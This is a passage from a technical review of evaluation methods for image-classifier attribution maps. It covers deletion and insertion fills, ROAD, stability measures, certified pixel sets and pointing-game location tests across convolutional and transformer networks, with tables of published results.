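The smoothness of a method's masks also largely predicts how it performs. Song and colleagues measured the roughness of each method's masks by their total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Roughness explained between 82 and 95 per cent of the variation in retrained accuracy at each level of removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Removing pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy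 until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, and the paper's own method, InputIBA, matched it only after smoothing.

These results weaken the case for VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared, since the pixels removed under both methods form compact areas. However, the results don't show that smoothness accounts for all of the two methods' lead. A fairer test would compare a VarGrad map with a plain gradient map blurred to the same smoothness.

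### ROAD: a fill based on neighbouring pixels

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", replaces retraining with a less conspicuous fill. Rong and colleagues proposed it in 2022, after finding that the shape of the removed area leaks information about the class. The fill gives each missing pixel a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. If several neighbouring pixels are missing, the program solves for all of them together. In a row with two missing pixels between brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.8, a simple average of the left and right neighbours gives 0.4 and 0.6. The filled pixels blend into the image, so the network can't easily detect which ones were removed. ROAD takes much less computation than ROAR because it only calculates the fill and runs the existing network.

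ROAD tests the existing network, which also answers the objection that ROAR tests new ones, but it still favors smooth maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps with a Gaussian filter improved their ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons. The way ROAD fills in removed pixels makes this preference likely. The fill restores an isolated pixel in a patch of sky almost perfectly, so removing that pixel has little effect even if the network uses it. When a large area is removed, the fill restores much less of it.

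### How the fill changes the ranking

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of fill matters when the network is not retrained. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 and 11 fills. The fills included black, the mean colour of the data set or of the image, the median colour, a random colour, two kinds of noise, and shuffled pixels. Two others scrambled the image's spatial frequencies.

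The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed substantially with the fill used to replace the removed pixels, so someone could often make a particular method look good by choosing a suitable fill. The rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer.

Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet-50, but that may not be a reason to prefer them. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training data by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for the nearest training image.

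The shape of the curves helps to explain this. In the four-patch example, 83 per cent of the area under the better deletion curve comes from its first half, when at least half of the image is intact. An insertion curve starts with only fill, and a highly ranked map raises the score while most of the image is still missing. Picard and colleagues infer that insertion gives better scores to maps that make the image familiar again in the fewest steps. This would make the rankings stable without making them faithful.

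Another group had proposed subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to make the ranking of methods depend less on the fill. Picard and colleagues tested this with twelve methods and ten fills, and found that the ranking still varied with the fill. They suggest that the earlier tests had not included fills that remove a lot of information.

They argue that a good fill should remove the information without making the image unfamiliar. None of the 11 fills did both well. The fills that lowered the network's class scores most also moved the image furthest from the training data. Some fills carried information themselves, since the network confidently assigned a class to an image that contained only the fill.

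Filling the missing area with a generative model can produce realistic images, but it may put back the evidence that was removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good map highlights the snow, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the network's score barely changes. The map then scores poorly on the test even though it highlighted the right pixels.

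Picard and colleagues' own fill is an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. It achieved a better trade-off than the other fills, but this is partly by design. They use low class scores as the measure of information removal, and zeros in this layer leave only the final layer's constants to produce those scores. The fill also has to be computed for each network, and the optimisation may not find the best image.

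### Why the fill favours some methods

The fill affects the test even in a linear model, for which Picard and colleagues derive the best ranking under two fills. With a black fill encoded as zero, replacing pixel i lowers the score by w_i x_i, its weight times its value. The first pixel removed is missing from every altered image, the second from all but one, and so on. The score summed over these images is therefore lowest when pixels are removed in decreasing order of w_i x_i. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a black reference, occlusion and RISE all produce this order in a linear model, so a black fill favours them.

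Their second result concerns a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each selected pixel. They state that the best order for this fill ranks pixels by weight alone, as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. The proof has a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to pixel i raises the expected score by 0.5w_i. Altering the pixels with the largest weights first therefore makes the total as high as possible, whereas a good deletion score is low.

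The four patches show the difference. Their order "by weight" is D, B, A, C. The table uses the average effect of the noise.

| Change to each patch | Expected scores, by weight | Area | Expected scores, reverse order | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added | 10, 20, 25, 27.5, 28.75 | 22.97 | 10, 11.25, 13.75, 18.75, 28.75 | **15.78** |
| Noise subtracted | 10, 0, −5, −7.5, −8.75 | **−2.97** | 10, 8.75, 6.25, 1.25, −8.75 | 4.22 |

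The result holds if the program subtracts the noise. If the noise averages zero, the expected score stays at 10 whatever order the pixels are deleted in, so deletion cannot distinguish the rankings.

The underlying idea is still sound if the test measures how far the score moves in either direction. With zero-mean noise, the typical movement is proportional to the absolute weight, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad identify the most responsive pixels. These two methods also did best under Gaussian noise in Han and colleagues' experiments.

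The second result also does not apply to the uniform-noise fill in Picard and colleagues' own experiments, because that fill replaces pixels instead of adding to them. For a linear model, replacing a pixel with noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as replacing it with mid-grey. The best deletion order then ranks each pixel by w_i(x_i − 0.5), its contribution relative to mid-grey. For the four patches, this order is A, C, B, D, which differs from both earlier rankings.

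### A breast MRI classifier

In medical images, an unsuitable fill can hide the differences between methods. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They computed deletion curves for 116 test scans with four ways of removing patches.

The black and white fills used values far outside the range of the scans, while a third fill used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth method, attention masking, needs no fill. A transformer's tokens exchange information through attention, and masking stops the remaining tokens from using the removed ones.

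The table gives the average area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.346** | 0.327 | 0.342 | **0.336** |
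| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.323** | **0.332** | **0.336** |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

(The table omits a further method, GMAR, because the paper prints two different sets of values for it under attention masking.)

With the black fill, every method's confidence interval overlaps that of the random ranking, so a researcher who tried only this fill might conclude that none of the maps worked. With attention masking, all four methods in the table clearly beat the random ranking. Poolpol and colleagues argue that the fixed fills make the scans unfamiliar to the model, but their figures support this mainly for black, because the two leading methods also clearly beat random with the white and lowest-intensity fills. The lowest-intensity fill is also dark but stays within each scan's range, so the problem with the black fill is more likely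 its extreme value than its darkness.

The same two methods led with every fill, but the fill affected the size of the differences between methods. The study covered one task and one network, which classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly. It did not include the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Its best fill works only on networks with attention, because convolutional networks have no equivalent way to ignore a patch.

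### Matching the fill to the meaning of "sensitive"

The right changes for a removal test depend on which of the three meanings of "sensitive" applies.

| Meaning | Change to the selected pixels | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal response | Small zero-mean noise, added to the existing values | Size of the movement in either direction |
| Contribution | The reference image used to compute the map | Fall in the class score |
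| Effect of removal | Whatever would be there if the evidence were missing | Fall in the class score |

A test of marginal response should use noise about as large as the changes the user expects. A black fill would be a poor test of a plain gradient map, as the four patches showed.

If a map measures each pixel's contribution relative to a blurred reference, the test should replace the removed pixels with blurred ones. The test can then show whether the map's contributions predict a nonlinear network's behaviour, which completeness does not guarantee. It favours methods that use the same reference, so it can't show that they are better in general.

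The best replacement for the removed pixels depends on what is being tested. Black is suitable for simulating dead pixels in a camera if they appear black. To test whether a classifier relies on a dog in the image, a plausible background is better than a black patch, but a generated background can restore evidence for the class if the network also uses the scenery. In a transformer, masking attention to the removed patches avoids having to choose a replacement, although the network may not have been trained with missing patches.

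Running the test with two reasonable fills shows whether the ranking of methods depends on the fill. A control as smooth as the map also helps, such as the same map shifted to a random position, or a map from another image. Randomly scattered pixels are too weak a control for Grad-CAM, because its highlighted areas are large and compact. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several different measures, because a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another.

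Someone who needs a fixed number of pixels should look at the deletion curve at that number, because the area under the whole curve also depends on how the map ranks pixels they will never select. In the breast MRI study with attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the full deletion curve. Over the first 30 per cent of patches removed, Gradient Attention Rollout had a slightly smaller area (0.110 against 0.117), but the confidence intervals overlapped.

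## Tests of stability under small changes

Stability tests record how the map changes when an image is altered so little that the class score hardly moves, whereas removal tests alter the image a lot and record how the score changes. Someone who finds the sensitive pixels in one video frame expects much the same pixels in the next frame if the prediction is the same.

A map can change for three reasons: the image is slightly different, the user picked different settings for the method, or the method drew different random numbers. Testing these separately helps because they have different remedies. For example, drawing more random samples only reduces the variation caused by the random numbers.

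### Two ways to measure instability

If Φ(x) is the map for image x, the max-sensitivity that Yeh and colleagues use is

SENS_MAX(x, r) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use a local Lipschitz estimate, which divides each change in the map by the size of the change in the image:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over the same images.

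Max-sensitivity is at most r times L(x), but near the point where a ReLU switches on, L(x) can grow much larger while max-sensitivity stays the same. The earlier ReLU with a bias of −10 has a gradient of 0 below x = 10 and 1 above it. With r = 0.2, max-sensitivity at x = 9.9 is 1 and L(x) is 1/0.1 = 10. At x = 9.999, max-sensitivity is still 1, but L(x) is 1,000. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays finite as long as the scores do, which makes it easier to estimate from random samples.

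Random samples tend to miss the nearby image that changes the map most, so the estimate is usually too low. Doubling every score in a map doubles both measures, so they can only be used to compare methods whose maps are on a common scale. A low value alone does not show that a method is good, because a method that gives every image the same map scores zero.

The table shows the max-sensitivity that Yeh and colleagues measured before and after smoothing with SmoothGrad. The maps are multiplied by the image, so the first row is in effect gradient times input.

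| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 1.16 → 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 → 0.29 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 1.09 → 0.41 |

Smoothing roughly halved the instability of the maps on MNIST and ImageNet but did little on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it hardly changed their infidelity (from 0.25 to 0.24 for the gradient).

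Yeh and colleagues also prove that a smoothed map's max-sensitivity is at most the average max-sensitivity of the unsmoothed maps around the image. Smoothing can still increase max-sensitivity for a particular image. For example, the capped score min(3a + b, 0.3) has zero gradient everywhere within a distance of 0.1 of the image a = 0.1, b = 0.9, so the plain gradient's max-sensitivity is zero. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 has a max-sensitivity of about 0.32, because moving the image towards the edge of the flat region puts more of the noisy copies on the slope.

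### Small changes to the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, they searched for the nearby image that changed the map most relative to its distance from the original. The maps from all seven methods changed, LIME's the most, and methods that test altered images were generally less stable than those that use gradients. They limited each search to 200 evaluations for most methods but 40 for LIME and SHAP. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so this probably made LIME look more stable than it was.

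Part of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling. Suppose two runs on the same image give maps that differ by 0.1. If the program compares two images 0.001 apart, using new random numbers for each, the difference between the maps divided by the difference between the images will be about 100, even if the change in the image had no effect.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also applied the search to a ResNet and a photograph of a bull mastiff. The altered photograph looked almost identical, and the probability of the class moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the plain gradient map changed markedly. The search looks for the worst case and was too slow to run on more than a few photographs, so this result doesn't show how often small changes alter the map this much.

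Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs with a SqueezeNet network. When they moved every pixel value up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect without changing the predicted class. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

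The 30 per cent overlap is still far more than the roughly 2 per cent that two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share in an image of this size. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The overlap measure counts a score that shifts to the neighbouring pixel as a complete loss. The low overlap is therefore a serious problem for someone who wants an exact list of pixels, but a smaller one for someone who wants a region.

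Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the second derivatives of the class score. A small change δ in the image changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear model, H is zero, so the gradient never changes. For a model with one nonlinear function, S = g(w · x), they show that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large relative change in the gradient, which makes large images more vulnerable. Consistent with this, the maps were more stable for the small images of CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet photographs.

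The one-function model, g(w · x), cannot explain why the pixel ranking changes. Its gradient is g′(w · x) w, so a change in the image multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor and does not change their order. The top pixels can change only if the network has at least two units with different weights.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) offers a geometric explanation. Images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns sharply between two neighbouring images on the surface, the surface must be strongly curved there. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

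A simple example is S = max(a, b), which a ReLU network can compute as a + ReLU(b − a). The two-pixel images (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) both score 0.5, and a person could hardly tell them apart. But they lie on either side of the kink at a = b, so the gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second.

| Method | Map of (0.50, 0.49) | Map of (0.49, 0.50) | Distance between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
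| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.08 |
| Removal of one pixel, black fill | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.01 |

The top pixel changes under all four methods, but the scores from SmoothGrad and removal barely change. Comparing top pixels would therefore make all four methods look unstable, while measuring the distance between maps would show instability mainly in the other two.

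Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the surface's maximal curvature and the distance along the surface limit how far the gradient's direction can turn. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds off the kinks and lowers that curvature. With β = 10 in the example, the gradient changes only from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). But the path along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so nearby images can still have very different maps.

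In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data, a change that has no effect on the model, and found that numerous methods then gave misleading maps. They propose that methods should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that a map should respond to such a transformation only as much as the model does.

The linear score f = 3a + b shows how a method can fail. Suppose the software subtracts 0.5 from every pixel and the network adds 2 to compensate, so that f = 3a′ + b′ + 2. The picture, the score and the gradient (3, 1) stay the same. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, however, gradient times input changes from (0.3, 0.9) to (−1.2, 0.4). The test has detected an unnoticed change of reference image, since zero now stands for mid-grey instead of black. Integrated Gradients changes in the same way if its reference stays at zero, but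 gives (0.3, 0.9) again if the user moves the reference to −0.5, the new value of black.

### Settings and random numbers

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, kept the image fixed and varied the settings of the explanation methods. They studied seven methods. Two of them, the plain gradient and gradient times input, have no settings. The other five were SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME, occlusion with a sliding patch, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches step by step for the smallest area to blur to remove the class score. The tests used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained to resist small worst-case changes to the pixels.

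Occlusion maps depend heavily on the patch size. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because covering a small part of the ball hardly affected the score. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. Even changing the patch width from 53 to 52 or 54 pixels altered how accurately the map located objects. For the two ordinary classifiers, the standard deviation of the error across these widths was about 10 per cent of the average error.

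LIME's maps often changed when only the random seed did. But changing the number of regions moved LIME's average insertion score over the whole data set about 130 times as much as changing the seed. The seed's effects largely cancel out over 1,735 photographs, but not for a user who has one photograph and one map.

SmoothGrad's maps from 50 and 800 noisy copies looked similar, but their pixel values differed, over five times as much for the ordinary ResNet as for the robust one. This difference is sampling error, because both maps estimate the same average, and using more copies brings the map closer to that average. Changing the noise level σ or the patch size in occlusion doesn't bring the map closer to a single answer, because each value corresponds to a different change to the image. Fixing the random seed makes any of these maps reproducible but doesn't make them more accurate.

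Sampling error also limits what one can conclude from Agarwal and colleagues' proof that SmoothGrad and continuous LIME agree in expectation. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, takes the proof to suggest that the difference between gradient methods and methods that alter the input is not meaningful on average. But a user sees the result of one run, and the two methods' results can be spread very differently around the same average.

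The robust classifiers gave much steadier gradient maps than the ordinary ones. When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the images, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after was about 36 times as high for the robust classifiers. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the ordinary classifiers' average must have been below 0.03. When the researchers changed the settings, the accuracy scores of the robust classifiers' maps also varied 2.4 times less on average.

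Robust training did not consistently make the maps from LIME and occlusion steadier. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because the training covers small changes to individual pixels, while these two methods hide whole patches. Robust training also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, from 69 to 51 per cent for GoogLeNet and from 76 to 56 per cent for ResNet-50. The steadier maps describe the robust classifier, so they do not help someone who has to explain the ordinary one.

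Smoothing the ordinary classifier's map can hide this difference. As Bansal and colleagues averaged over more noisy copies of each image, SmoothGrad's maps of the ordinary ResNet grew more like the robust ResNet's plain gradient maps, with structural similarity up to 1.4 times as high on average. Guided backpropagation raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. Bansal and colleagues warn that this could mislead users, since the two networks are quite different. Both networks may also use some of the same pixels, and noise may have hidden this overlap. Structural similarity cannot confirm this, because it can also rise simply because both maps are equally smooth.

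### When a faithful map should change

All these tests assume that a good map stays the same when the image barely changes. In the example S = max(a, b), this assumption is wrong if the map is meant to show marginal response. The score depends only on pixel a in the first image and only on pixel b in the second. The plain gradient shows this correctly, while a map that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of the images.

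Ghorbani and colleagues say the same about their own results. The gradient correctly measures the network's response at both images, so the large difference between the maps is a sign that the network is fragile, not that the method is broken.

According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, how stable a map should be depends on its purpose. They imagine a classifier that relies on the object in every image but also on background noise that differs from one image to the next. An engineer debugging this classifier needs a map that includes the noise. A scientist who wants to learn about the objects needs the parts that the classifier uses consistently, and may reasonably want the map to be even more stable than the model.

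Yeh and colleagues show that if a map changes much more than the function it explains, its infidelity must be large for some nearby image, which helps to identify when instability is a fault. For example, the rapidly changing derivative of the earlier ripple function gives wrong predictions for a brightness change of 0.5 but accurate ones for a change of 0.001. A user therefore has to decide which size of change matters before judging whether a map is too unstable.

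Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the method's instability from the network's by changing the definition of a similar image. Under their definition, an image x̃ is similar to x if it is close to x and also gets nearly the same logit for the predicted class:

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |S(x̃) − S(x)| ≤ δ.

Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of variations of x that keep its class and stay within the logit limit. A lower OSR is better. Adding random noise is a poor way to find these variations. For one example image, noise of up to 0.05 per value caused the network to misclassify about half of the copies. The method therefore trains a small generative network for each image to produce them. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

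Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays with versions that had seen the training data only once or twice. An older sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently for the two kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the barely trained one. OSR gave the same ranking for both. They take this as evidence that OSR measures a property of the methods and does not depend on how well the network has learned.

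This evidence is weaker than it seems because OSR compares maps by their distance, so a method with larger scores gets a worse result unless the maps share a common scale. Such differences in scale could keep the methods in the same order across networks. The examples also allow a logit difference of up to 5, enough to change the odds of the class by a factor of about 150 if the other logits stay the same.

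A stricter limit would not settle the dispute either. The two images of max(a, b) have the same score and are only 0.014 apart, so they count as similar for almost any ρ and δ, yet the network uses a different pixel in each. Dombrowski and colleagues' argument is also about images with equal scores, but a network can reach the same score in different ways.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were unstable but had higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and fidelity. They measured fidelity with the faithfulness correlation described earlier, filling pixels with black or with the average image. This test measures contribution, so it suits Integrated Gradients and gradient times input better than SmoothGrad, which measures marginal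 response. Yeh and colleagues found no such trade-off for moderate smoothing.

### Certified sets of pixels

The tests so far measure how much a map changes only for the images tested. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a procedure that guarantees that particular pixels keep their label for every image within a fixed distance of the original. It works with any attribution method.

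1. Choose a percentage K. In any map, label the top K per cent of pixels 1 ("important") and the rest 0.
2. Make n copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and compute and label the map of each copy.
3. For each pixel, test whether one label has a probability above a threshold τ. If so, certify the pixel with that label. Otherwise, abstain.

The guarantee covers any change to the image with a length below

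R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (this Φ is unrelated to the map Φ(x) above). The standard settings are σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, R is about 0.10. The reason is that moving the image by a distance d can lower a label's probability from τ to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − d/σ), and this reaches one half when d = R. Strictly, then, a certified pixel keeps its majority label. If someone repeats the procedure at the changed image, the probability may have fallen below τ, and the procedure may abstain.

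The guarantee applies to the labels from many noisy copies, so it does not show that a pixel's label in the ordinary map is stable. It also has a 0.1 per cent chance of error because it relies on samples. With n = 100, strict thresholds cannot be met at that error rate. A label with a true probability of exactly 0.95 would appear in all 100 copies 0.6 per cent of the time, which is above the 0.1 per cent limit, so even a unanimous result is not enough for a threshold of 0.95. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to that value, the results of every method dropped to zero.

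A radius of 0.10 is very small for a photograph. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over them alters each by about a fifteenth of one brightness level. The random noise in Ghorbani and colleagues' test was roughly 120 times as long. The certificate is useful because it holds for the worst possible direction of change, but it doesn't cover the differences between two ordinary photographs of the same scene.

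Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They computed each map both at the pixels and at the network's last spatial layer, enlarging that layer's coarse grid to the size of the image. To test whether the maps highlighted the correct location, they placed four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid and measured the share of pixels certified as important that fell in the correct photograph. Chance would give 25 per cent. The table summarises the results for ResNet-18.

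| Method | Map at the pixels | Map at the last spatial layer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Most pixels certified; near-perfect location at K = 10 | Many certified; good location |
| LRP | Second most certified; near-perfect location at K = 10 | Many certified; good location |
| Occlusion | Far fewer certified than RISE; near-perfect location at K = 10 | Many certified; good location |
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | Almost none certified | Most certified; location no better than chance |
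| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Almost none certified | More certified; good location |
| CAM, Grad-CAM and three variants | Location worse than chance | More certified; CAM and Grad-CAM near-perfect at K = 10 |

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation did well only because they produced an almost constant grid pattern at the last layer. Most methods had fewer certified pixels at larger radii, which need more noise. RISE again did best on the transformer, but that comparison excluded LRP and CAM (the forerunner of Grad-CAM) because they are hard to adapt to transformers.

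Anani and colleagues conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance of stability, localization and faithfulness. Their LRP uses the epsilon rule only in the fully connected layers, and most of the convolutional layers use a rule that keeps only positive contributions. Rules of this kind can produce maps that hardly depend on the class, which would also make them stable. The good results on the grid suggest that the maps still depend on the class at least partly, but the conclusion about LRP does not extend to other versions of it.

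RISE's stability comes partly from its coarse masks. They start as grids of 6 by 6 cells, so each cell covers about 37 by 37 pixels, and we can learn little about the network from the certified boundary between two neighbouring pixels. Certifying RISE also takes much more computation than certifying LRP. With 6,000 masks for each of 100 noisy copies, RISE needs 600,000 forward passes per image, while LRP needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

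A deletion test measured faithfulness by blackening only the pixels certified as important. Among pixel-level maps, those from LRP and RISE produced the steepest fall in the network's confidence. However, when a method has almost no certified pixels, the test has almost nothing to delete, so its results also partly reflect stability.

The share of certified pixels can also mislead when K is small, because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. If a method ranked the pixels at random for each copy, then with K = 5 each pixel would fall outside the top 5 per cent in about 95 per cent of the copies. Given enough copies, the procedure would certify the whole image as unimportant. Someone who wants a set of sensitive pixels should count only those certified as important.

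The 12 methods do not include SmoothGrad, which also averages over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the scores, so one copy with an extreme derivative can put a pixel in the top K per cent, whereas the certification procedure averages the labels and so counts each copy equally. The plain gradient did poorly because few pixels kept the same label in enough of the noisy gradient maps. This does not show how SmoothGrad would have done, because certifying it would require averaging about 50 gradients for each of the 100 copies before labelling the pixels. A user who has the individual gradient maps from a SmoothGrad run can count how often each pixel appears in the top K per cent without any further passes. With only 50 copies, the counts give a rough indication of which pixels are stable under noise.

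## Tests against known object locations, on different architectures

Location tests compare a map with the position of the object in the image. Someone has to mark the object in each image, but the images don't have to be altered, so there is no fill to choose. The results also depend on the network, and some methods that reliably locate the object on a convolutional network miss it on a transformer.

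### The pointing game and exact masks

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, and the map's overall score is the share of images with a hit. Nishankar and colleagues use photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, and mark each object by its bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. The boxes cover 59 per cent of the image on average, so a randomly placed peak scores about 0.6. A map that always peaks near the centre would do better, because most of the boxes are central.

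The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map and the exact outline, or mask. It measures the share of the total score that lies inside the mask:

EBPG = Σ_{p∈M} R_p / Σ_p R_p,

where M is the mask and R_p is the score of pixel p, which must not be negative. A uniform map gets the mask's share of the image, 0.18 on average. Since the boxes cover 59 per cent, most of the area where a peak counts as a hit is background.

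The two measures can rank two maps in opposite orders. Suppose the object covers 20 of 100 pixels. A map with the value 10 at one object pixel and 1 at every other pixel scores a hit, but only 27 per cent of its total is on the object. A second map has the value 5 at every object pixel, 6 at one background pixel and 0 elsewhere. It misses because its highest value is on the background, yet 94 per cent of its total is on the object. The second map is much better for someone who wants a set of pixels.

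### A map off the object can be right

Both measures assume that the network uses the object. Suppose a network recognises speedboats by the water, which contributes 0.7 of the class score, and the boat, which contributes 0.3. A map that shows these contributions exactly has an EBPG of 0.3, while a map that puts everything on the boat gets 1 and hides the network's reliance on the water. A location test therefore measures plausibility unless there is separate evidence that the network relies on the object.

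Image grids like those used to test certified pixels, which join photographs of different classes, avoid part of this problem. For photograph i, the grid pointing game computes the share of the map's positive score that falls in it:

L_i = Σ_{p∈i} A⁺(p) / Σ_p A⁺(p),

where A⁺(p) is the attribution of pixel p if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the positive scores in a 2-by-2 grid add up to 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first photograph gets 0.6, compared with 0.25 for a uniform map. The water around the speedboat now counts as correct because it is in the same photograph. On the other hand, the test cannot show which pixels within the photograph matter, and the network was not trained on grids. Two photographs may also share a background that the network uses.

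A map can also get a good location score from very few pixels. In Anani and colleagues' certified version of the grid test, pixel-level maps from the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients had the highest location scores on Wide ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, although almost none of their pixels were certified as stable. The stable pixels were mostly in the right photograph, but there were too few of them to give a usable set.

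In synthetic images, the experimenter decides what matters, as in the earlier test with a shape and a digit in each image. CLEVR-XAI does this with rendered scenes and questions about them. For the question "What colour is the small cube?", the cube is the relevant object. FunnyBirds uses artificial birds built from separate parts. A tester can redraw a bird without its beak and compare the fall in the class score with the score the map gave the beak. Redrawing the bird avoids leaving an unnatural patch of fill. Even when we know which object or part is relevant, we still don't know which of its pixels the network uses. Results on simple drawn scenes may also not carry over to photographs.

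### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In an August 2026 preprint, Nishankar and colleagues apply 13 methods to eight networks and report using the same 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs throughout. The methods include the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, occlusion, RISE and LIME. Each map explains the network's predicted class.

The networks differ mainly in how they combine information from distant parts of the image. ResNet-50 uses convolutions. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, uses attention between all pairs of patches. Swin-B restricts attention to windows, and PVT-v2 reduces the set of patches that each patch attends to. MaxViT-S combines attention within local blocks with attention over a sparse grid across the whole image, while MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with attention. EfficientViT-B1 and B2 use linear attention,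 which omits the usual softmax and takes less compute. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so differences in their results may partly reflect size.

Each cell of the table gives the pointing-game score, followed by the EBPG.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.51 |
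| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.42 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.43 |
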